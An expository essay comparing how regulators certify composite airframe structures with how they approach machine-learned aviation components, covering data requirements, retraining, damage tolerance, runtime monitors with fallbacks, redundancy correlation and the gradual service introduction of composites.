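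The data requirements in the second issue of EASA's concept paper resemble a material specification. They cover the data's accuracy, resolution and origin, the quality of the labels, protection against corruption, and how completely the data represent the operational design domain. The developer must also be confident that the data will still apply while the component is in use. If another company labels the data, the developer must specify the labelling quality required.

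Developers rarely train on raw data. They may crop images, fill in missing readings with an average or remove values that look wrong, and EASA wants them to make sure after each step that the data still meet the requirements. These checks matter because a developer can remove a case the network should be trained on, such as a landing straight into a low sun, because it looks like an outlier.

Besides separate training and test data, EASA expects an independent set of validation data, which engineers use to choose between versions. It would insist on strict independence for more critical components but might accept some overlap for less critical ones. That concession is easier to defend because engineers can estimate its effect. If 10 per cent of the test images also appeared in training, and the network gets all of those right, a true error rate of 2 per cent will be measured as 1.8 per cent.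 This estimate is only reliable if near-copies also count as overlap. Images from the same landing can be near-copies, so engineers should assign whole landings, rather than single images, to one set or another.

Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that developers must be able to trace each version of a model from the raw data through preparation and training to the final weights. Configuration control supplies the records they need to do this. If a network malfunctions, engineers can then find out what went into it and which other versions share the same data.

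### Matching the installed model to the trained one

Valot, Mechouche and colleagues (2026), in *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator*, follow this process for a network that estimates a helicopter's weight at take-off. Helicopters have no weight sensor, so operators add up conservative estimates for the airframe, crew, fuel and payload. A better estimate would help with terrain warnings and calculating how long mechanical parts will last. Valot and colleagues, most of whom work at Airbus Helicopters, assume the network needs assurance level C.

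The network receives 14 flight parameters, such as speed, altitude and engine power, at 25 moments half a second apart. No formula connects these 350 numbers to the weight, so the engineers cannot write down the correct output for each input and set statistical requirements instead. The average error on the test data must be below 3 per cent of the maximum take-off weight, which would be 150 kilograms for a 5,000-kilogram helicopter. The engineers must also be at least 99 per cent sure that the average error over the whole operational design domain is within 5 per cent of the test figure, so the average error for that helicopter could be as high as 157.5 kilograms.

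Those results describe the network on the computers that trained it, and moving it to aircraft computers can introduce small discrepancies. Valot and colleagues therefore require the installed model's output to match the trained model's bit for bit. They also replaced some of the usual functions inside the network with simpler ones that run faster and keep every value within a fixed range. A separate requirement limits how much the output may change when the inputs change by the smallest amount the computer can represent.

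Engineers don't have to decide how much disagreement is safe if the installed model agrees exactly with the trained one. When a developer can't achieve exact agreement, someone has to set a safe limit and test the complete installed model against it. Bezzecchi and colleagues note that checking software or hardware items separately cannot confirm that the installed model matches the trained one.

Airframe manufacturers must make every glued joint anew, whereas a trained network can be copied bit for bit. In that narrow sense, the "manufacture" of learned components is almost perfectly controlled. The uncertainty is in training, which resembles design as much as manufacture.

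### Draft rules and a late standard

EASA is turning its guidance into regulations. It published its first proposal, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. EASA describes the proposal as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, written in response to the requirements for high-risk systems in the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The proposal covers AI assurance, human factors and ethics.

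EASA sorts AI applications by how much they leave to people, on a scale separate from assurance levels A to D. At Level 1 the AI assists a person. At Level 2 it can also act under a person's oversight, and at Level 3 it acts with little or no human involvement at the time. Aviación al Día's *EASA Publishes Its First Regulatory Proposal on Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (2025) reports that the proposal addresses Levels 1 and 2 and includes both supervised learning and unsupervised learning, which finds patterns in unlabelled data.

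EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 that would apply this general framework to particular areas of aviation, according to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025). Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026) reported on 10 September 2026 that the second proposal had not appeared and that EASA had yet to respond to comments on the first, whose comment period had closed in March.

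On 3 June 2026 EASA released Proposed Issue 3 of its concept paper, which extends the guidance to Level 3 applications, symbolic AI (which reasons from explicitly stated knowledge) and reinforcement learning (in which a program learns by trial and reward). EASA invited comments until 12 August. EASA (2026) presents the document as the last concept paper planned under its current AI roadmap.

Both agencies need a detailed standard that developers can follow. The joint committee of SAE International and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, is writing one, numbered ARP6983 by SAE and ED-324 by EUROCAE. Their presentation to the FAA, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave June 2026 as the target for publication. The committee was then working through about 1,800 comments from its first ballot and planned a second for March.

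The standard missed its target date. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) lists it as an unpublished draft on 2 October, and in late October EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, still showed a draft with a new target of 31 December 2026. Supporting documents, including one on use cases and one on reinforcement learning, are due in June 2027. EASA had worried about such a delay because it wanted the standard in time to support its rulemaking.

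The standard will also be narrower than EASA's proposals when it appears. Its first issue stops at level C and covers only supervised learning with a frozen model. This is awkward for the helicopter project, whose design includes both the weight estimator and a second learned model that flags unfamiliar inputs. The second model uses unsupervised learning, so the standard covers the estimator but not the model meant to safeguard it.

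### Process against product

The FAA worries that the draft favours process over evaluation of the finished model, which is a more basic concern than delay or scope. Bezzecchi and colleagues report this concern but do not develop the argument behind it. The most persuasive version of that argument starts from the differences between glue and software. A factory has to control bonding because it makes every joint afresh and cannot test a joint's long-term strength without destroying it. Tests do not wear out a frozen network, and every copy is identical. A developer may also follow every step of a good process and still produce a bad network, which only an evaluation of the network itself could reveal.

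EASA's best argument is that a model's behaviour "cannot be separated from the data and learning process used to develop it". It made this argument in a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific regulators in September (EASA, 2026).

Suppose a company's labelling instructions are ambiguous, and its staff label every wet taxiway as a runway. Only 500 of the million training images show wet taxiways, so just 0.05 per cent of the labels are wrong, but the network learns to treat wet taxiways as runways. If the same staff labelled the test images, the test will count this error as correct.

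This fault is the closest equivalent to a weak bond in a learned component. The network passes because the fault also affects the test, and adding more images from the same source would not help. An auditor might notice the problem in an afternoon by reading the labelling instructions, whereas rechecking 1,000 labels at random would give only a 39 per cent chance of finding even one of the bad ones.

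Defenders of product testing could answer that a regulator should require test data from somebody else, labelled under separate instructions. That would expose the fault, but the regulator would then need to know who labelled the data and how. This is information about a process, which a test result cannot supply.

The committee denies that it has neglected the product. SAE International and EUROCAE told the FAA that the draft takes a performance-based approach in which system requirements guide performance as well as data quality and process. EASA's guidance also focuses less on process than the dispute suggests. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that developers have to qualify their training software only if they want credit for it, and that EASA prefers to rely on the frozen model as far as possible. The two sides differ mainly in emphasis, but if the agencies ended up accepting different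 evidence, a company might have to pay to certify the same component twice.

### Training variables with a known effect

The argument for process control succeeds for bonding because engineers can vary one thing, such as the waiting time after surface preparation, and measure how the joint's durability changes. Those measurements can justify a limit of eight hours. Without them, a factory could keep perfect records of its waiting times and still not know whether its joints would last.

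Only some training variables have a similar link to the result. The grouping below is inferred from how training works, not taken from a regulator's list.

| Variable | What engineers can establish about its effect |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic in the installed copy | Identical weights and arithmetic give identical outputs |
| Overlap between training and test data | They can estimate how far it inflates the score, given full records |
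| Random mistakes in the labels | They can add mistakes on purpose, retrain and measure the error |
| Number of examples of a known condition | They can leave some out, retrain and measure the error in that condition |
| Random starting weights | They can train many networks and compare them |
| Consistent mistakes in the labels | Test data with the same mistakes will not reveal the effect |
| Conditions that nobody thought to include | They have nothing to measure |

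Engineers could measure the effect of random labelling mistakes by deliberately mislabelling 1, 2 and 4 per cent of the training images and training several networks at each level. If the error on a clean test set rose from 1.0 per cent to 1.1, 1.3 and 2.0 per cent, they could justify a limit of 1 per cent on labelling mistakes, just as bonding engineers justify a limit on waiting time. The 500 mislabelled wet taxiways would fall well within that limit, but the experiment doesn't show that they are harmless, because it scattered its mistakes and the real ones are all in the same place. The limited-disbond option for glued joints fails in the same way.

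Engineers can qualify a training process as a whole by repeating it from different random starting weights, which gives a different network each time. If 29 such networks all meet a requirement, engineers can be 95 per cent confident that at least 90 per cent of the networks from that process would meet it. The same reasoning gives 29 specimens for a B-basis value. However, all 29 networks share one set of training data, so they are more like specimens from a single batch. Testing them does not show whether networks trained on data from another year or another supplier would meet the requirement.

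These links also apply only to errors that are common enough to measure. Nobody can find out how labelling mistakes affect a failure that happens once in a billion hours, because it is too rare to observe in an experiment. Bonding engineers face a similar problem, but they can reduce it by ageing joints in hot, damp air, which speeds up a process they understand fairly well.

The FAA therefore has the better case for components at levels C and D, where direct tests of the model can provide most of the evidence. Process records mainly show that those tests were run honestly and that the labels were sound. At the higher levels the dispute matters less than it seems to, because the tests would take too long and no one has measured a link between the training process and failures as rare as those levels require.

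### Retraining as a change of process

An appendix to the FAA's circular sets out what a manufacturer must do if it changes a material or process after certification, for example because a supplier has stopped making a product or the factory has found a cheaper or better method. The FAA requires the manufacturer to recertify the affected structure, but the amount of work depends on the change. The last column below gives the nearest equivalent for a network, which is again an inference.

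| Change to a composite | What the FAA asks for | Nearest change to a network |
|---|---|---|
| A different fibre or resin, or a new surface treatment for the fibre | New design values and tests of structure, as for an alternative material | A new network design, or a different kind of camera |
| The same fibre and resin, combined on another machine or by a licensed supplier | Statistics to show that key properties match the original population | The same data and settings, with new starting weights |
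| The same material with a different cure, surface preparation or tooling | Tests at every level the change might affect, to decide whether the result is identical or alternative | The same design, with more or different training data |
| Minor items, such as the backing paper on the raw material | No submission, but a proper system for screening such changes | A new file format with identical outputs |

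Most retraining belongs in the third row. Developers usually retrain because they have found a fault and collected more data to correct it. They want the same network with one weakness removed, but they can't assume that they have it. Similarly, the FAA says that a new composite material may pass every test in the original specification and still produce parts that fall short of the original engineering requirements, because the specification was only a check on the old material.

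A manufacturer that improves a material needs a new acceptance limit for it. The FAA gives the example of a newer carbon fibre that is over 20 per cent stronger than the old one. Suppose the old fibre's strength averaged 100, with a minimum of 90 for each batch, and the new one's averages 120. A batch of the new fibre at 95 would pass the old limit, although it is 21 per cent below average and something has clearly gone wrong with it. For the same reason, a developer who halves a network's error rate should tighten the acceptance limit for later versions.

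Average error is also a poor way to compare an old network with a new one. Suppose both process the same 100,000 images and errors fall from 500 to 400. The new network may have corrected 250 of the old mistakes and made 150 new ones. Pilots who had learned where the old network was unreliable would now meet errors where the old network was right. Engineers can list those 150 images in minutes, and a regulator would have good reason to ask for the list.

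Valot and colleagues store the weights of their helicopter network separately from the program that uses them, so they can retrain the network without affecting the certification records for the code. This is sensible, since the code has not changed. But new weights are still a substantial change, closer to a new resin than to new backing paper, because they determine what the network does.

The composite rules offer one economy that networks cannot use. If a manufacturer makes a minor change that is meant to reproduce the same material, tests on small specimens may be enough. A network has no small specimens, so its developer must test the complete new version. Repeating the tests is cheap once the data exist, which creates a different difficulty. Suppose that an acceptance test has a 5 per cent chance of passing a network that is slightly too poor. A developer trains ten such networks,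 one after another, and tests each on fresh data. The chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40 per cent.

That network's test result would look good. The regulator could discount it properly only if the developer had kept records of the other nine.

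## Surviving damage, and surviving a wrong output

Hail, runway stones and dropped tools will damage even a carefully built wing, so airframes rely on damage tolerance. The nearest equivalent for a learned component is a runtime monitor, a separate device that checks the component during operation and can switch to a simpler fallback. Both methods assume that something will go wrong and depend on detecting it in time.

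### What an impact does to a composite

A fatigue crack in metal starts small and grows under repeated loads, so the metal loses strength gradually. An impact can weaken a composite at once, but repeated loads afterward often do little further harm. The FAA's *Damage Tolerance and Fatigue Evaluation of Composite Rotorcraft Structures* (2011), a rule for helicopters, sets separate requirements for composites partly because of this difference.

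A blow can separate the plies inside a laminate while leaving only a shallow dent on the surface. Manufacturers therefore carry out an impact survey, striking realistic pieces of structure with blunt and sharp objects of several sizes to find the impacts that do the most harm and leave the least visible sign. Service records help them choose which impacts to test, but the FAA warns that the worst possible impacts may not have happened yet.

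The FAA sorts the resulting damage into five categories.

| Category | Typical damage | Who must find it | Strength that must remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Barely visible dents, small scratches, permitted manufacturing defects | Nobody, since it may stay for the aircraft's whole life | Ultimate load |
| 2 | Visible dents, deep gouges, detectable separation of plies | Trained inspectors, at scheduled inspections | More than limit load |
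| 3 | Large, obvious damage, or damage that causes a fuel leak or cabin noise | Ground or operations staff, within a few flights | Limit load, or close to it |
| 4 | Damage from a burst engine rotor, a burst tyre, a bird strike or severe hail in flight | The crew, at the time | Enough to finish the flight with gentle manoeuvres |
| 5 | Damage from a severe collision with a service vehicle or an abnormally hard landing | Whoever saw or caused the event, who must report it at once | None specified, because the event is outside the design criteria |

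Barely visible impact damage is at the limit of what a visual inspection can reliably find. Inspectors may never see it, so the wing must remain able to carry 150 per cent of limit load with such damage for as long as it flies.

A structure with Category 3 damage is allowed to be weaker than one with Category 2 damage, even though the damage is worse, because the aircraft will make only a few flights before somebody notices. *Durability & Damage Tolerance Testing and Analysis Protocols*, by Tomblin and Seneviratne, reproduces an earlier FAA table that required the damaged structure to withstand limit load in both categories. The FAA's later circular requires more than limit load for Category 2, where the aircraft may fly for months before the next inspection.

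Engineers do not calculate the remaining strength for Category 5 damage and rely on people to report what happened. They are supposed to make the structure tough enough that any event this severe leaves obvious damage, but the FAA acknowledges that some events leave no clear mark on a composite. If a driver backs a truck into a fuselage and sees no dent, that driver may be the only person who can stop the next flight. Category 5 also includes hard landings, one of which may have caused the Electra's hidden mount damage.

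The helicopter rule follows the same logic. Before 2011, a helicopter had to carry limit load with any damage an inspection could find. The FAA now ties the required strength to how likely the damage is, how easily inspectors can detect it and how often they look. If inspectors might miss the damage altogether, the part must keep its ultimate strength or have a retirement date.

### Why a stable dent can be worse than a growing crack

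Under the "no-growth" approach, engineers deliberately damage a specimen, apply the repeated loads of service and show that the damage has not spread. They then load the specimen to measure its remaining strength. An engineer used to metal might wrongly conclude that nobody needs to look for a dent that never grows.

The danger is the time that the aircraft spends in a weakened state. Suppose that a growing crack takes a wing below 110 per cent of limit load only in the last 500 flights before an inspector finds it. A large dent takes another wing below the same level immediately, and nobody finds it for 10,000 flights. If one flight in ten million meets a gust that would break either wing, the risk is

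500 ÷ 10,000,000 = 1 in 20,000 for the crack, and

10,000 ÷ 10,000,000 = 1 in 1,000 for the dent.

The stable dent is twenty times as dangerous, even though it would pass any test for growth. The FAA therefore bases inspection intervals for no-growth damage on how much strength the damage removes and how likely the damage is. It also compares the time the structure spends below ultimate strength with the time it would accept for a slowly growing crack. It does the same for arrested growth, where damage spreads until a joint or stiffener stops it.

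### From impact to repair

Suppose a tyre throws a stone against the underside of a composite wing. The stone makes a dent 2 millimetres deep and separates the plies over an area 60 millimetres across. Nobody notices the dent on the next walk-round. Over the following weeks it becomes shallower as the laminate relaxes, and inspection procedures have to allow for this effect.

Six months later an inspector finds the dent under the lighting that the manual prescribes. The manufacturer's tests showed that a wing with similar damage can still carry 120 per cent of limit load, so the wing's strength has been below ultimate load for six months but never below limit load. The dent is Category 2 damage, and the inspection found it as planned.

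The dent reveals little about the damage underneath, so a technician maps the separated plies with ultrasound. Damage up to the manual's allowable damage limit, say 25 millimetres, can be left unrepaired. Above that, the manual gives an approved repair for damage up to the repairable damage limit, say 100 millimetres. Anything larger needs new analysis and tests, or a new part.

When the damage measures 60 millimetres, the technicians dry the laminate, cut away the damaged plies, prepare the surface and bond on a patch. They cannot reliably detect a weak bond afterwards, so the FAA expects the repair's design and size limit to leave enough damage tolerance. The repair must restore ultimate strength. On a control surface, the technicians also have to consider the repair's weight, because extra mass, like lost stiffness, can cause flutter even in a part that is strong enough. They record the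 repair, and the FAA recommends reporting it to the manufacturer, which can then revise its list of likely impacts.

### Monitor, switch and fallback

ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), numbered F3269, describes a similar precaution for components that nobody can fully assure. ASTM is a standards organisation, and it wrote the practice mainly for unmanned aircraft. The component can be a trained network or any other function that has not been through the usual assurance process. Four assured parts surround it:

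1. An input manager rejects impossible data, such as a compass reading of 400 degrees, and checks that independent measurements agree.
2. A safety monitor compares the component's output, or the aircraft's behaviour, with a trigger threshold.
3. When the monitor detects a breach, a switch disconnects the component and connects a fallback, which ASTM calls a recovery function.
4. The fallback keeps the aircraft within fixed safety bounds and, if possible, brings it back to a state where the component can take over again.

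The threshold has to lie inside the safety bounds, because detection and recovery take time. Suppose a network steers an aircraft along a taxiway at 10 metres per second and lets it drift sideways at 1 metre per second. The aircraft must not stray more than 8 metres from the centreline. If the monitor and switch need 0.6 seconds, the aircraft drifts 0.6 metres before the brakes come on. Braking takes another 4 seconds, during which it drifts 2 metres more. The threshold can therefore be no further out than

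8 − 0.6 − 2 = 5.4 metres.

Setting it at 3 metres would leave more margin but cause more false alarms. ASTM expects designers to set an acceptable rate of false alarms and to prevent rapid switching back and forth.

They must also work out where the protection applies. A monitor is no use without a working fallback, and vice versa, so the system is protected only in conditions that both cover:

protected conditions = (all that the monitors cover) ∩ (all that the fallbacks cover).

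If the monitors cover 95 per cent of planned conditions and the fallbacks cover 90 per cent, the overlap could be as small as 85 per cent. Designers must keep the system within that overlap.

The assurance level of the four surrounding parts depends on how much harm a failure of the component could do. The network can remain unassured, and its developers can update it after certification with fewer changes to the approval, which would ease the retraining problem. ASTM adds that having a monitor does not justify designing the component badly.

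ASTM's first example is a system on American F-16 fighters that takes control from the pilot when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. The pilot is the unassured component. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) calls this kind of run-time protection the most likely near-term way to certify advanced controllers, but notes that the F-16 system contains no machine learning. The system's record is evidence for monitors and fallbacks in general, but provides little evidence of how well they would catch a network's mistakes.

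### Two trials

*Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes a demonstration at Collins Aerospace with a real learned component. A neural network used camera images to estimate how far an aircraft was from the centreline of a runway or taxiway. Three conventional monitors estimated the same distance, one using GPS, one using ordinary edge and pattern detection in images, and one using measured acceleration. A selector chose the estimate with the highest confidence. Another program predicted where the aircraft would stop and commanded it to continue at normal speed, slow down or halt.

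The slow command avoids needless stops on a runway, which are themselves dangerous. In the taxiway example, halving the speed halves the sideways drift and cuts the distance the aircraft needs to detect the fault and stop from 2.6 metres to 0.8. It also gives the network and monitors more time to improve their estimates.

The engineers then deliberately tested badly trained networks. They trained one only on morning images and ran it at four in the afternoon, and trained another only on afternoon images and ran it at noon. The monitors intervened both times and kept the aircraft safe. The test is much like striking a wing panel before testing its strength, and as useful, but it doesn't show how often the monitors would miss a fault that nobody had planned.

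A gentler arrangement has flown on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe a computer that repeatedly simulates a backup manoeuvre, a level turn through 180 degrees, and works out how close it would bring the aircraft to its limits. As the margin shrinks, the computer blends the pilot's command with the backup:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot + λ × backup,

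where λ rises from 0 towards 1. The pilot keeps some control unless λ reaches 1.

In September 2024, the aircraft completed all 14 test points over five flights. Pilots tried to break through altitude limits and a virtual boundary on the map, and the system stopped them. The aircraft exceeded the 4 g limit set for these tests by fractions of a g because its controls respond in a more complicated way than in the computer's model. It also bobbed when a pilot kept pushing against an altitude limit. Singletary and colleagues attribute the bobbing to leaving the pilot partly in control, and could reduce it by giving the backup more authority.

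In these flights, the safety filter supervised a human pilot. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) reports a simulation in which a neural network flew the same aircraft and a related safety filter steered it away from another aircraft. Plans for flying such a network have been cautious. The safety measures in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) include a human safety pilot, extra distance between aircraft, and tests of the protection with a scripted controller as well as with the network.

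Designers can also limit what the network is allowed to do. *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023) considers three uses for a network that reads airport signs. In the first, it only displays the signs to the pilot, so a failure has minor effects. In the second, it can trigger a warning or automatic braking. In the third, it feeds the signs to a system that steers the aircraft by itself, and would need level B or A. The network's task is the same in all three, so restricting its authority may be the easiest safety measure available.

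### How far the comparison holds

The comparison below is an inference from the two sets of rules.

| Damaged composite | Learned component | Does it hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Damage | Wrong output | Partly: the wrong output may be brief, but the fault in the weights stays |
| Detectability of a dent | Detectability of an error | Only if something else can supply or check the answer |
| Residual strength | Safe fallback, such as braking or a go-around | Yes, if the fallback works in the conditions that caused the error |
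| Inspection interval | Time to respond | The calculation is similar, but the time is far shorter |

A fault in the weights is most like a stable dent. It is present from the first flight and does not grow, but it remains until someone retrains the network. If the fault produces a dangerous output on one flight in 100, a fleet that makes two million flights a year will have 20,000 dangerous outputs. A monitor that catches 99.9 per cent of them will still miss 20. A safe dent still needs inspection, and an error that the monitor keeps catching is likewise a reason to repair the network.

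The most obvious difference is how much time there is to decide. An inspector who is unsure about a dent can fetch a better instrument or keep the aircraft on the ground. A monitor may have a few seconds on a taxiway and only milliseconds in a fast flight-control loop, and must decide with the data it has. Stopping is a good fallback only on the ground. In the air, the aircraft needs another way to keep flying, which must be ready before anyone knows it is needed.

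Detection is a deeper problem. Larger dents are usually easier to see, so the damage that weakens a wing most tends to be found soonest. High-energy blunt impacts can cause serious damage that is hard to see, and the FAA requires extra strength to allow for them. A neural network's serious errors may be no easier to detect than its minor ones. It can label a taxiway as a runway with the same confidence it assigns to a real runway.

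### Monitoring what a network sees

GPS could check the taxiing network because position can be measured in more than one way. It could not check a network that detects people standing on the taxiway, and a monitor that could recognise people reliably would be a better choice for the main job than the network itself. Cofer raises the general concern that engineers may not be able to define a monitor and fallback that are easier to verify than the network.

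A complete specification makes it possible to avoid this difficulty. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) studied networks that compress the advice tables of two simplified collision-avoidance systems. They ran each network on every entry in the original table and stored the correct advice for the entries it got wrong in a small correction table. The aircraft's computer checks the correction table first and uses the network only if it finds no entry there. In the best designs, the network was right for at least 97 per cent of entries. The network and correction table together were almost a thousand times smaller than the original table for horizontal manoeuvres, and more than ten times smaller for vertical ones.

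This monitor needs no judgement, because its designers already know every error. However, the guarantee covers only the points in the table, so it applies to an encounter that falls between points only if the system first rounds it to one of them. The tables for the real systems are also up to 10,000 times larger. Christensen and colleagues describe earlier work that used formal verification to cover the spaces between points, but only for fixed speeds and one moment in the encounter. None of this helps with camera images, because nobody has a table of right answers for them.

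A common substitute is out-of-distribution detection, which measures how much an input differs from the training data. Koutsoukos, in *Assurance Monitoring in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, describes a family of methods and an evaluation that included airport images. In one version, a second network learns to compress ordinary images and reconstruct them. It tends to reconstruct unfamiliar images badly, so the size of its error can serve as a score for strangeness. Engineers record the scores of n ordinary images that they kept out of training. If k of those score at least as high as a new image, the new image gets the value

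p = (k + 1) ÷ (n + 1).

If four of the 999 stored scores are at least as high as the new one, p is 0.5 per cent. An alarm set at 1 per cent should go off for no more than about one ordinary image in 100, provided those images come from the same conditions as the ones used for the stored scores.

At ten images per second, a false-alarm rate of 1 percent still allows 360 false alarms an hour. Engineers can require several strange images in a row before the system responds, but this delays the response, and false alarms tend to occur on successive images.

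Detecting an unfamiliar input is also different from detecting a wrong output. The network may handle an unfamiliar image correctly. If its training data labeled wet taxiways as runways, a wet taxiway will look familiar and the monitor will not raise an alert. In the Collins demonstration, the familiarity monitor's role was suitably limited to helping the aircraft recover from a temporary slow or halt command.

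### Faults that every copy shares

A stone dents one wing, but a fault in a network is in every aircraft that carries the same version, and one bank of fog can trigger it in all those approaching an airport. They may then need the same fallback at once. A go-around is safe for one aircraft, but thirty in an hour would put a heavy load on air traffic control and use up fuel reserves.

The FAA recognises the same weakness for composites, saying that fail-safe joints do not give adequate safety against "the systematic problem of a bad bonding process applied to a fleet". A runtime monitor can do better because it may catch a shared fault in every aircraft, but only if the monitor does not have the same fault.

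Installing two networks and acting only when they agree is a tempting way to get that protection. Suppose each is wrong with probability p, and their errors have a correlation of ρ. For small p, Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, give the chance that both are wrong as about

ρp + p².

If two networks each fail on one input in 1,000 and their errors are independent, both fail on one input in a million. With a correlation of 0.01 between their errors, they fail together on about one input in 91,000. With a correlation of 0.6, they fail together on about one in 1,700, so the second network hardly helps.

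The measured correlations were close to the last of these. Gottschalk and colleagues trained pairs of small networks to recognise handwritten letters or simple colour photographs.

| Training data for the pair | Letters | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| The same images | 0.71 | 0.73 to 0.74 |
| Separate images | 0.57 to 0.58 | 0.65 to 0.66 |

Giving the two networks different designs or starting weights made almost no difference. Training them on separate images helped somewhat, though both sets still came from the same collection. Rewarding networks during training for making different mistakes could bring the average correlation down to zero, but the individual networks became less accurate.

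These simple networks misread between 9 and 34 per cent of images, so an aviation network with far rarer errors might behave differently. Proving this would take roughly as much data as testing the pair directly, as it would with ordinary software.

Ordinary software has the same problem even when different AI systems write it. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment using 48 programs written with different combinations of AI model, coding tool and programming language. On a million inputs, 27 programs never failed and the worst failed 10,469 times. The programs failed together too often for their failures to be independent.

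### Different sensors and methods

The best solution is to use monitors that work on different physical principles. Fog blocks a camera's view but doesn't affect a GPS receiver, and GPS jamming doesn't affect a camera. Gottschalk and colleagues tested a simplified version by giving networks views of three-dimensional digits from different directions. This reduced the correlation between the networks more than their other methods did, but not enough to treat the networks as independent. They point out that cameras, radar and laser sensors differ more than these views did.

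Even dissimilar monitors can have hidden connections. In the Cofer design, the vision monitor can reset the GPS monitor's position, and the inertial monitor starts from the best estimate of the other two. A vision error at the wrong moment could therefore affect all three. The inertial monitor also gets worse with time. If its measured acceleration is wrong by a constant 0.01 metres per second squared, its position error after t seconds is

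½ × 0.01 × t²,

or 0.5 metres after 10 seconds and 18 metres after a minute. It can cover a short loss of the other sensors, but on an 8-metre limit it needs a deadline, much as damage in a wing does.

The benefit of any monitor depends on how often it misses the errors that the network really makes. Suppose a network is wrong on one landing in 1,000, and its monitor misses 1 per cent of the faults that engineers insert in tests. Multiplying the two gives one undetected error in 100,000 landings. But if half of the network's errors happen in low sun, where the monitor misses 20 per cent, the true figure is

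0.0005 × 0.20 + 0.0005 × 0.01 ≈ 1 in 9,500.

The monitor is then about ten times less useful than it appeared in the test, although both measurements are correct. Engineers need to test the monitor on the network's own mistakes, in the conditions that produced them.

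## Service experience and gradual introduction

In 1973 airlines began flying carbon-fibre spoilers on some of their Boeing 737s. Spoilers are hinged panels on top of a wing that reduce its lift, and an aircraft can survive losing one. The Boeing 787, the first large airliner with mostly composite wings and fuselage, entered service 38 years later. Developers of learned components are also starting with functions whose failure does little harm. It is much less clear how much those components' service hours will help a regulator judge a network whose failure would be catastrophic.

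### From spoilers to wings

Before the mid-1980s, manufacturers used composites on airliners only for control surfaces and secondary parts such as wing edges, according to the US Government Accountability Office's audit *Status of FAA’s Actions to Oversee the Safety of Composite Airplanes* (2011). They then used composites for tails, and later for the structures that hold fuel and passengers.

| Year | Aircraft | Composite parts |
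|---|---|---|
| 1973 | Boeing 737, Lockheed L-1011 | Trial spoilers and fairings |
| 1980 | Boeing 727 | Trial elevators |
| Mid-1980s | Boeing 737 | Trial tailplanes on five aircraft |
| 1988 | Airbus A320 | The whole tail, for the first time on a production airliner |
| 1995 | Boeing 777 | The tail |
| 2007 | Airbus A380 | Parts of the wings and upper fuselage |
| 2011 | Boeing 787 | Most of the wings and fuselage, and about half the aircraft's weight without engines |
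| 2015 | Airbus A350 | Most of the wings and fuselage |

The trial parts belonged to a NASA programme, which the US Army joined in 1979. The programme was meant to build confidence that composites would last in long service, and it let airlines develop inspection and repair procedures before anyone committed to production. It put 350 parts on airliners, military transports and helicopters, and by June 1991 they had flown a total of 5.3 million hours. Dexter and Baker report in *Flight Service Environmental Effects on Composite Materials and Structures* that the composite parts generally did better than metal ones because they suffered less from corrosion and fatigue.

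*The 737 graphite composite flight spoiler flight service evaluation* covers 111 spoilers with carbon-fibre skins over an aluminium frame, which accumulated nearly 1.2 million flight hours. After the fifth year their strength had changed only modestly, and in two cases a trailing edge had come apart and the core had corroded. But badly corroded spoilers tested after seven and eight years of service had lost 35 per cent of their strength.

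Water had seeped through cracked paint and sealant and corroded the spoilers' aluminium fittings. Over about two years, the corrosion spread under the skin along the front spar until skin and spar separated. The carbon fibre did not cause the damage. A spoiler that had flown for seven and a half years without corroding had kept its strength, and one with almost 38,000 hours over 15 years was 8 per cent stronger than the average new one. Flight hours were a poor guide to this problem because corrosion takes years of damp to develop, and a large fleet can fly a million hours in less time than that.

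The programme also withdrew the baggage doors on Bell 206L helicopters because the thin sheets glued to their honeycomb core had bonded so badly. Lightning destroyed part of the trailing edge of a DC-10 rudder, and inspectors then discovered that mechanics had forgotten to refit the rudder's lightning protection strap.

Fittings, glue and forgotten straps caused trouble in service, but coupon tests in the laboratory had correctly predicted how the laminate itself would age. AMTAS (2022), a research centre at the University of Washington, describes a tailplane from the programme that was taken apart after 18 years of service. It contained 1.1 per cent moisture, as its designers had predicted, and had not degraded significantly.

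### The conditions set for the 787

Boeing applied to certify the 787 in March 2003. A Boeing engineer told AeroSafety World (2007) that the aircraft was evolutionary rather than revolutionary, since Boeing had 30 years' experience with composite parts. The FAA accepted much of that experience but still wrote 15 special conditions for the aircraft. GAO reviewed the five that concerned the composite wings and fuselage.

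| In force from | Subject | Why the existing rules were inadequate | What Boeing had to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2007 | Fire spreading along the fuselage | They tested the insulation and assumed an aluminium skin | The skin resists flames and gives off nothing hazardous |
| October 2007 | Surviving a crash | No rule covered how a whole fuselage behaves on impact | Occupants are as well protected as in similar metal aircraft |
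| October 2007 | Tyre debris hitting the fuel tanks | They covered only the access panels in the wing | Debris cannot cause a hazardous leak anywhere in the tank area |
| November 2007 | Fuel fire after a crash | They assumed aluminium wings | The wings and tanks endure a pool of burning fuel for at least five minutes |
| December 2010 | Lightning igniting fuel vapour | Full compliance was impractical for some features | Ignition through those features is extremely improbable |

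The first four conditions cover cases where the rules relied on aluminium's properties without stating them. The tyre rule protected only the access panels because long experience had shown that the aluminium skin around them would stop debris. Nobody had comparable experience with composite wings, so Boeing had to produce evidence that their skin would also stop debris, which manufacturers of metal wings had never needed to prove.

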